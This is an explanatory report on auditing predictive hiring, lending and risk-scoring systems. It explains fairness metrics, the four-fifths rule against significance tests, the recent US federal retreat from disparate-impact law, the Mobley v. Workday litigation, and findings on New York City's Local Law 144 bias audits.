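# Auditing predictive AI systems in use, and the harms that disparate-impact tests miss

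## What is a predictive system in use, and what is an audit of one?

A predictive system is software that estimates an unknown or future fact about a person to inform a decision about them. Banks use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will get worse, and child-protection offices to estimate which families a social worker should visit. An audit is an independent check of such a system, intended to hold someone accountable for what it finds. The audit that lawmakers most often require compares the rates at which the system selects people from different groups, usually defined by sex and race, which detects some harms but misses others.

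Regulators and researchers call a predictive system "high-risk" or "consequential" when it informs decisions that can change someone's income, health, liberty or family life. In practice, that means systems used in hiring, credit, public benefits, medical care, education, child protection, policing and the courts. A music service that predicts what people will like is not in this category. High-risk uses are common. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI, according to the US health department's technology office (ASTP, 2025). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk scores in pretrial release decisions.

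The vendor is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the organisation that makes decisions with it. They are often different, because many public bodies lack the data and staff to train their own model. Liu and colleagues point out that the vendor usually developed the model on a different population from the buyer's, so the accuracy figures in the sales material may not hold where the buyer uses it.

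### One applicant, from record to rejection

Suppose someone named Dana applies to be a warehouse supervisor. She fills in a form, uploads her work history and takes a short online test. The employer wants to know whether she would be good at the job, but no database records that about anyone. So the vendor chooses an outcome that the employer's files do record, such as whether past hires were still employed there after a year with a satisfactory rating from their manager. This outcome is called the target variable.

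Nearly every real system makes some such substitution. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists what eight prominent systems were meant to estimate and what they predicted instead. A tool for finding patients with high medical risk predicted healthcare costs. A tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicted placement in foster care or repeated referrals within two years. The lender Upstart predicted repayment or future salary in place of creditworthiness.

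The model then turns Dana's answers into a score of 0.58. Roughly, this means it estimates that 58% of people with records like hers would meet the target. The employer's threshold for shortlisting is 0.60, so Dana misses out by 0.02. The threshold doesn't depend on anything about Dana. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in their textbook chapter *Classification*, the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so an employer that worries more about making a bad hire than about missing a good one will set it higher. The threshold also depends on how many interviews recruiters have time for.

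A recruiter now looks at the ranked list and may or may not scroll down far enough to open Dana's file anyway. How much people defer to a score varies widely. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but largely ignored it. Dana's recruiter does not scroll down, so Dana stays in her old job and the employer never learns how she would have done.

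### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and we know how each would have performed if hired, which no real employer could know. A confusion matrix is a table that compares the system's predictions with these actual outcomes.

| | Would have met the target | Would not have met it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| Not shortlisted | 100 | 480 | 580 |
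| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome is true (400 of 1,000, or 40%). The false negative rate is the share of capable people the system turned away (100 of 400, or 25%). The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people it shortlisted (120 of 600, or 20%). Precision is the share of shortlisted people who would have met the target (300 of 420, or 71%). The selection rate is the share of the whole group that was shortlisted (420 of 1,000, or 42%).

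"Positive" means only that the model predicted the outcome in question. In hiring, that outcome is good, so a false negative hurts the applicant. In lending and criminal justice, the predicted outcome is usually a default or a new offence, so a false positive hurts the person being assessed. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

Now add another 1,000 applicants, from a group with a base rate of 20%, and keep both error rates the same. The system shortlists 150 of the 200 who would succeed and 160 of the 800 who would not. Precision falls to 150 in 310, or 48%. The general relation is

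precision = (1 − FNR) × b / [(1 − FNR) × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

where b is the base rate and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. If b differs between two groups and the error rates do not, precision has to differ. The employer could raise precision in the second group by using a stricter threshold there, but it would then turn away more of that group's capable people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is no accident of the numbers chosen: when base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy all the common fairness criteria at once. The base rate also deserves some suspicion of its own. It is the rate of the recorded target, so if managers rate one group harshly, their harshness is already inside the 20%.

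Calibration concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. A score is calibrated if, among people who receive 0.6, 60% turn out to meet the target, and the same holds for every other value. It is calibrated by group if this is true within each group. A calibrated score can still be wrong about Dana, because it describes everyone who scored 0.58. Barocas and colleagues warn against reading it as one individual's probability.

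In practice, most of the bottom row of the table is blank. The employer can follow the people it hired and get some idea of precision, but it has no performance record for the people it rejected, so it cannot work out either error rate from its own files. A selection rate needs only the row totals, which probably explains much of its appeal to people who write audit rules.

### What makes a check an audit

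Several other exercises look like audits. In an impact assessment, usually done before launch, an organisation forecasts whom a system might hurt and how. A pre-deployment test runs the model on historical data that the developers kept back from training. In routine monitoring, the operator watches a live system for falling accuracy, breakdowns and complaints.

Good test results before launch can be very misleading. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that informs pre-trial decisions in American courts, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that adopted it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the original data. Risk thresholds that suited the original data led these courts to detain too many people.

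Monitoring would catch some of this, and many deployers do monitor. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that, among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored it after installation. ASTP adds that fewer hospitals did so for all or most of their models. These checks are not necessarily audits, because a hospital can judge the results itself and share them with nobody.

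Birhane, Steed and colleagues' *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as its purpose. "Independent" means separate from the team that built the system, so the auditor can still work for the same company. This definition distinguishes audits from other assessments better than timing does. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) places audits mostly after a system is in use, but the UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* marks all nine of its types of technique, including impact assessments and performance tests, as usable during live operation.

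Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) would change where auditing ends and monitoring begins. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, they argue that audits should run continuously and estimate the risk that a live system is breaking a set rule, because data and users change after any one-off inspection. Their statistical reasoning seems right, but a continuous measurement that only the operator sees lacks the accountability that Birhane and colleagues ask for. The methods are also immature. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed systems and reported repeated calls for guidance on basics such as field studies and incident monitoring.

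### Who does the auditing

Employees carry out internal audits, usually with full access to the system, but the public rarely sees what they find. One exception made headlines in 2018, when Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) includes this case among others.

Contractors audit for a fee, with whatever access the contract gives them. Computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested the code on deliberately biased data. The company then advertised a "third-party audit". Researchers objected in an open letter that pymetrics had paid for the study and that several pymetrics employees had co-written it.

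Outside auditors have no contract with the company and usually work without its permission. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, analysed COMPAS, a score sold to American courts that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Outside auditors choose their own questions, but they can often study only a system's inputs and outputs. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for auditors, reports relatively few successes among outside audits.

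The terms for these audits differ between papers and can mislead. Costanza-Chock and colleagues call them first-, second- and third-party audits. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to hire. When a law mentions an "independent audit", it helps to check who pays for it.

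### How much audits differ

Birhane and colleagues gathered 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, governments and consultants. Most of the academic audits examined a product, model or algorithm. Only a handful examined what Birhane and colleagues call the ecosystem, meaning the people and institutions around a system. In one of these, researchers held workshops with frontline workers and families affected by child-welfare algorithms. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of the abstracts of product and model audits, and "accountability" in 14%. The academic studies seldom had a visible effect at the time of publication. Foxglove, a British legal non-profit, used complaints, testimony and lawsuits rather than statistics, and its cases helped end the Home Office's use of an algorithm for sorting visa applications.

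That sample is now four years old. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents collected in late 2024 and kept 58 that audited something beyond the model alone. Together, the 58 claimed to assess 33 different qualities. Technical performance appeared in 69% of them, lack of bias in 45%, and oversight, roughly who has the authority to overrule the system, in 7%. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an audit method instead of applying an existing one. Because the reviewers selected for breadth, the ordinary AI audit is probably narrower than these.

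### What every audit has to settle

Two competent auditors could examine the tool that rejected Dana and have almost nothing in common.

| Choice | A narrow audit | A wide audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit audited | The score and threshold | The whole route from advert to job offer, recruiters included |
| Harm looked for | Unequal selection | Also wrong data, capable people rejected, no way to appeal |
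| Population | Last year's completed applications | Also people who gave up halfway |
| Data | The employer's logs | Logs, test applications, interviews, later job performance |
| Comparison | One group against another | Also hiring with the tool against hiring without it |
| Standard of failure | An impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's) below 0.8 | Limits on error rates and on uncorrected mistakes as well |
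| Who sees the result | The employer, with a short public summary | The regulator and applicants too |

The first step is to define the unit of the audit, meaning what it will examine, because everything else depends on it. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from two statisticians who found it very hard to make a biased coin for their students, because the bias in a toss comes from the thrower's hand. An auditor who tests only the coin will find no bias. Similarly, HireVue, another candidate-screening company, kept its most disputed features, facial analysis and predictions of employee performance, out of an audit, and the auditor it hired found no bias.

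An auditor who chooses a population must also decide how to divide it into groups. Race might be self-reported, based on a measure of skin tone or guessed by a stranger, and these methods produce different groups. The pymetrics audit found no gap beyond its threshold, but it did not examine combinations of groups, so it could not have found a problem specific to Black women, for example.

The older way to gather audit data is by experiment. Starting in the 1960s and 1970s, auditors of the American housing market sent out actors who differed in race but used matching incomes and scripts, and recorded who got the flat. Constructed cases like these isolate the cause of a difference. Logs show what happened to actual applicants, but the cause is harder to isolate because those applicants never come in matched pairs.

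Audits usually compare groups, but Liu and colleagues call for also comparing the tool's results with what the institution would have done without the software. A tool with a visible racial gap may be more or less unequal than the judge or recruiter it replaced, and an auditor can't tell which by comparing groups within the tool's output alone.

Even when all of that is agreed, an audit's result can depend on the standard it applies. The vendor of COMPAS responded to ProPublica that the scores were calibrated across racial groups. Vadlamani and colleagues treat this dispute as a disagreement over the specification, and Chouldechova's result shows how both sides could be correct about the same scores. ProPublica published its analysis, so others could dispute it, whereas HireVue required a non-disclosure agreement for access to its auditor's final report.

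## How does a disparate-impact test work, and what can it show?

The comparison of selection rates comes from American employment law, where it is the first step of a three-step argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a worker can bring two kinds of claim under it. In a disparate treatment case, the worker argues that the employer deliberately treated people differently because of one of those characteristics. In a disparate impact case, the worker argues that a neutral-looking practice shut out one group more than another without sufficient justification, and doesn't have to prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

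Software can lead to either claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, sued iTutorGroup over an algorithm that automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The company settled for $365,000, as Kim and Eisler (2026) recount in the law-review essay *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. Most screening models contain no such explicit rule. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) notes that lawyers usually treat automated decisions as disparate impact cases because it is hard to attribute intent to a model.

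### From Griggs to the four-fifths rule

The Supreme Court created the doctrine in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance. The Court held that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

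The Court did not say how large a gap had to be. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the usual threshold of 80% to guidance that California issued in 1972. They could not find an official reason for the number. According to an anecdotal account, some drafters wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they settled in between. The drafters also knew that enforcement staff could not run statistical tests, so they wanted arithmetic that anyone could do.

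In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the four-fifths rule in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC had as many as 80,000 investigations a year at the time and needed a way to choose among them. In the official questions and answers that followed, the agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

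### The three steps of a case

A plaintiff must first show a disparity and name the "particular employment practice" that caused it. Naming the practice can be harder than showing the disparity. In Wal-Mart v. Dukes (2011), women tried to bring 1.5 million claims together, but the Supreme Court held that letting thousands of managers use their own discretion was not a uniform enough practice to join the claims.

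The plaintiff also has to choose a population to compare with the people selected. Watkins and Chen give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn, who could be compared with women in Brooklyn, which they serve, or with women in all of New York City, from which the department recruits. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. For a hiring test, this has traditionally meant checking scores against job performance. The employer in the warehouse example would have to show that people who score highly on its tool make better supervisors.

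If the employer manages that, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the employer has refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that would serve the same purpose about as well, with a smaller disparity and without undue hardship. A gap in selection rates therefore doesn't decide a case by itself, however large it is.

European Union law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant must show that an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation responsible must then show that it has a legitimate aim and that its means are appropriate and necessary. A practice is hard to defend as necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim, so the search for alternatives happens at this stage.

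The directives set no numeric threshold, and claimants can use evidence other than statistics. In Seymour-Smith (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that denied unfair-dismissal protection to employees with less than two years' service. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, so the women's rate was 0.89 times the men's. The judges doubted that this gap was large enough on its face to indicate sex discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could do so if it persisted for a long time.

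### Two tests that can disagree

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the employer shortlists 60 men and 45 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%. The impact ratio is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule.

A significance test is a check on whether chance alone could easily produce a gap this large. A common version for two rates is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

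where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the rate for everyone together (105 of 400, or 26.25%). The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a chance difference, which here is 4.4 percentage points. The actual gap is 7.5 points, so z is about 1.7. By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96, so this one is not. A process that treated men and women identically would produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time.

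Now suppose a much larger employer has 20,000 applicants of each sex and selects 30% of the men and 28.5% of the women. The ratio is 0.95, which passes easily, but z is about 3.3. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand times. At the men's rate, the employer would have selected 300 more women.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significant at 5%? |
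|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% and 22.5% | 0.75 | 1.7 | Fails | No |
| 20,000 | 30% and 28.5% | 0.95 | 3.3 | Passes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 42% and 31% | 0.74 | 5.1 | Fails | Yes |

The two tests disagree because the ratio measures only the size of the gap, while z also depends on how many people applied. If the first employer had about 270 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, its gap would be statistically significant. An auditor should report both results, and preferably the raw counts, so that readers can see which result is due to the sample size.

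The last row of the table is the hiring tool from the earlier worked example, which had the same error rates in both groups. It fails both tests because the groups' base rates were 40% and 20%. An auditor cannot tell from these results whether that difference is real or comes from managers who rate one group harshly. The employer would have to argue that point at the second step.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The first employer rejected 70% of men and 77.5% of women, a ratio of 0.90. So for the same 400 applicants, the employer fails the rule if the auditor counts selections but passes if they count rejections.

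Watkins and Chen report that courts put more weight on significance tests than on the four-fifths rule. A federal court recently decided that satisfying the rule was not an adequate defence when other tests showed a significant disparity. The federal office that oversees government contractors no longer mentions the rule in its compliance manual, although the office's predecessor promoted it in 1974.

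### How a rule of thumb became a definition

Computer scientists gave the four-fifths rule a second life. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a formal definition under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if

Pr(selected | minority) / Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

Watkins and Chen describe the changes that turned the 1978 text into this formula. Certain agencies treated a low ratio as evidence of disparate impact, but the formula treats it as the definition. The original rule applied to employment decisions, while the formula covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome. The formula also compares selection rates with the majority's rather than with the highest group's, so it cannot flag the majority's lower rate when a minority group has the highest.

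The formula also treats a ratio of exactly 0.8 differently from the 1978 rule. If the first employer had shortlisted 48 women, it would have had that ratio, which satisfies the rule but counts as disparate impact under the formula.

Toolkits that developers use to check their models for bias then spread the definition. The ones Watkins and Chen surveyed had been downloaded at least 600,000 times in total by February 2022. One of them, Aequitas, gave a "pass" to ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 and applied that range to other measures too, including false positive rates. The documentation for a toolkit from pymetrics, the candidate-screening company, called four-fifths a legal requirement. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but at least one data scientist who looked for one there took 80% from a rival toolkit.

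Watkins and Chen are right that this is bad law. Lending regulations, for example, don't mention the four-fifths rule. It may also be bad engineering, because a developer can adjust a model until the ratio reaches 0.81 without knowing why the gap existed or whether the model predicts anything useful.

### What the test has going for it

The simple comparison still has two strengths. It doesn't require proof of intent, which is useful because models have no intent in the ordinary sense and employers seldom record theirs. It also requires little access, because an auditor can calculate the ratio from the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, without seeing the code or the inputs.

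The best feature of a disparate-impact test may be that it doesn't use the target variable, so missing records for rejected applicants and prejudiced ratings of the people hired can't distort it. The auditor still has to choose which groups to compare and in what population, but outsiders can understand and dispute those choices.

A disparity also gives the employer a reason to look for a better model, which it might not otherwise do if the first one was accurate enough.

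### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Finding an alternative to a human decision-maker is very hard, because nobody can redesign how a recruiter thinks. Kim and Eisler point out that a software vendor, by contrast, can remove an input, retrain the model on more representative data or switch to a simpler one, and then measure how the disparity changes.

Such changes often cost little because of multiplicity, the existence of many models that perform about equally well on the same task. Emily Black and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that a less discriminatory alternative will therefore often be available. Suppose the vendor of the warehouse tool trains 50 versions with slightly different inputs, and each classifies between 77% and 79% of past applicants correctly. Their impact ratios might still range from 0.70 to 0.88. A vendor that checks only accuracy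 could end up with any of them. (The versions would also disagree about individual applicants such as Dana, which is a separate problem.)

The area of law determines who has to search for a less discriminatory alternative. According to Watkins and Chen, regulators may ask a lender for evidence that it chose the least discriminatory model that still provides enough value. Under Title VII, the plaintiff has to prove that such an alternative exists. Cen and colleagues describe how difficult this can be for someone challenging a large model that screens CVs and video interviews. The plaintiff can't afford the computing power or gather enough data to train a rival model, and the vendor refuses to share its own data or model because they are trade secrets.

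Their proposal is to estimate whether a better model exists without building it. Imagine a chart with a dot for each possible model. The horizontal axis is the gap between the groups' selection rates, and the vertical axis is the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Cen and colleagues use binary cross-entropy loss, which for one person is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to what actually happened)

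Dana's score was 0.58, so her loss is 0.54 if she would have met the target and 0.87 if not. The model's loss is the average of everyone's losses.

The Pareto frontier is the curve on this chart that shows the lowest loss any model can achieve at each size of gap. If the employer's model is on the frontier, the employer can reduce the gap only by accepting worse predictions. If the model is well above the frontier, a less discriminatory alternative exists.

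Normally, finding the frontier means training many models as large as the employer's. Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the frontier shifts as models and datasets grow. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, uses them to fit the formula to the case, and extrapolates to the size of the employer's model. The formula gives an upper bound on the frontier's loss, which is enough for the plaintiff because if the bound is lower than the employer's loss, the true frontier must be lower too.

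The method is promising but far from ready to decide a lawsuit. The experiments used synthetic data, although the formula still worked when that data violated its assumptions. An employer could also object that cross-entropy loss is not its business goal. The plaintiff would need test data and, from the defendant, a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. Other search methods already work for simple models that use a few form fields, so the formula matters most for large models that process text or video.

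### Sound law, missing data

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law suits algorithms better than it suits people, and they give three reasons. Many legal scholars have argued that the law fits algorithms poorly and that legislators need to write new law, a view Kim and Eisler find too pessimistic.

An algorithm is consistent, meaning that it applies the same criteria to every applicant. Language models vary from one run to the next, but their overall patterns are stable. In one study, researchers had them assess about 361,000 CVs and found consistent racial and gender disparities. An algorithm is also replicable, so a plaintiff's expert can run it again with one input changed. It is also "flat", meaning that a single process produces the result, without the mix of mood, habit and office culture behind a manager's decision. Kim and Eisler add that a plaintiff can attempt the first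 step even if the model is a black box, because that step requires only inputs and outputs. The black box may even hurt the employer at the second step, because a company that can't explain its model will struggle to show that the model is job-related.

So why have there been so few successful cases? Kim and Eisler's answer is that applicants seldom know that an algorithm rejected them, and those who do know see only their own result. They propose three remedies:

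- Courts should let testers sue after sending in fictitious applications, as testers for housing discrimination already can.
- Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms should have to report outcomes by group.
- Regulators should have a right to see aggregate results, without source code or trade secrets.

This diagnosis seems mostly right, but the essay makes algorithms sound simpler than they are. Even if a model is a single process, the hiring system around it usually isn't, because employers choose their own settings and thresholds, and recruiters may ignore the ranking. The essay also covers only disparities between groups, not harms that come from treating everyone alike.

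Kim and Eisler modeled their reporting proposal on the EEO-1 form, on which employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce. In a setback for the proposal, the EEOC (2026) proposed in July 2026 to abolish the form and several related reports. It voted in December to drop the 60-year-old requirement, which covered tens of thousands of companies, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement*.

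### The federal retreat

The vote was part of a wider campaign against disparate-impact liability. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using disparate impact in their own enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026).

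In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination. The next month the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. Enforcing those regulations had depended on the government, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce them. In January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate impact regulation. Tenants and home buyers can still sue, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims.

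Employment followed on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The department reasoned that employers who can be liable for unequal results, whatever their intentions, will protect themselves by hiring according to race. According to the opinion, disparate-impact law should prohibit only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted by the law firm KMM, 2026).

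The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceeded its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By late October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

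Defenders of the doctrine also appeal to merit. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law holds any screening device to the right standard, which is whether it measures what the job requires. Without that standard, she writes, AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

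The administration's worry about quotas is partly justified if courts stop at the first step, because an employer that expects trouble whenever its ratio drops below 0.8 has a reason to hire with that ratio in mind. The worry is less justified when courts apply all three steps, because an employer can keep a job-related test unless someone finds an alternative that works about as well. Since 1991, Congress has also barred employers from adjusting test scores by race.

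But some tension remains. Kim and Eisler concede that fixing a model may require its designers to consider protected characteristics, and the Supreme Court has become increasingly hostile to that.

For now, the retreat affects the work of federal agencies more than the law itself. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the June opinion doesn't amend Title VII or bind courts, and a later administration could reverse it. Workers can still bring their own cases, and the most important one about AI is well under way.

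### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a large human-resources software vendor, and got none of them. One rejection arrived within an hour. He sued Workday itself in February 2023, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes the litigation.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate impact claims to proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, because he had plausibly shown that a common policy applied to everyone in the group. Kim and Eisler see the ruling as proof of their point about algorithms, because the software was the single practice that the plaintiffs in Wal-Mart lacked.

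Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026, Lin rejected its argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as HR Dive reported. In June she allowed claims under California law, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The plaintiffs have had less success getting data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, lawyers at Duane Morris, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026. Workday had tested its tools for bias, but the magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right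 to demand it from them. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it.

Maatman and colleagues advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This advice is sensible for a defendant, but if companies follow it, the best evidence about these systems will be the hardest to obtain.

Workday now cites the missing data in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November. In them, the company asked Lin to reject several proposed classes and break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

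Workday also disputes that there was a single practice. The plaintiffs are challenging three features, which two companies built using different data. Each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. According to Workday, applicants described being rejected or hearing nothing back in the same way for the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as for nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments or on whether the software discriminates. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

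## What did New York City's compulsory bias audits find?

New York City makes some employers publish the kind of data that the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday have struggled to get. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Before using certain automated hiring tools, an employer must have had an independent auditor compare the tool's results across groups within the past year, and must post a summary of the audit on its website. Most of the published impact ratios are above 0.8, but few employers have published any, and the underlying data is often too poor to show how a tool treats real applicants.

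### What the law requires

The law covers hiring and promotion tools that use statistics or machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the city's test. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

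Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the tool. Dana's employer needs an audit if it lets the score decide who reaches the shortlist. A second employer that buys the same software but gives the score no more weight than a recruiter's reading of the CV doesn't need one. Each employer makes this judgement for itself. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, read the public comments on the draft rules and found that civil-society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", predicting that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the words, as industry commenters wanted.

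If a tool advances or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's "scoring rate", the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then converts either kind of rate into impact ratios.

The groups are defined by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, so the audit can reveal a problem specific to Black women but not one specific to older or disabled applicants. An audit under this law would therefore not have tested the age claims against Workday. The racial categories come from the federal EEO-1 form, which the EEOC has voted to drop, so the city may have to write its own categories.

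Local Law 144 sets no limit on the disparities an audit may find. It doesn't bar an employer from using a tool that selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, as long as the employer publishes the figures. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool and explain how to request a different process, but they don't have to grant the request unless another law requires it. All these duties fall on the employer, not the vendor. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

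### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched for audits in the autumn of 2023, as a determined job-seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 5% had posted an audit. That figure may be too high, because the researchers' list included employers that they already knew had posted one.

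The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell what a missing audit means, and they list seven possible reasons an audit might be missing. The employer may not use such a tool, or may use one in a way that it thinks the law doesn't cover. It may have sent its notices by email. It may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or may be withholding a bad result. Researchers can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers, and only the employers have that information. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

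One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had decided not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported the same reaction from other employers, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Applicants may not benefit from this, because a human recruiter may screen them instead, and no law makes an employer publish a recruiter's selection rates.

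Some employers are probably hiding bad results. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, then took it down before the students began their search. Lawyers could reasonably advise clients to withhold a bad audit, because a year of maximum fines for one violation comes to $547,500, while a plaintiff can use a published low ratio as the first step of a disparate impact case. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the full set of audits would, but nobody can estimate how much better.

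### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues compiled the largest collection of these audits for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). The city keeps no central register, so they spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the old results. By early November 2024 the team had 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

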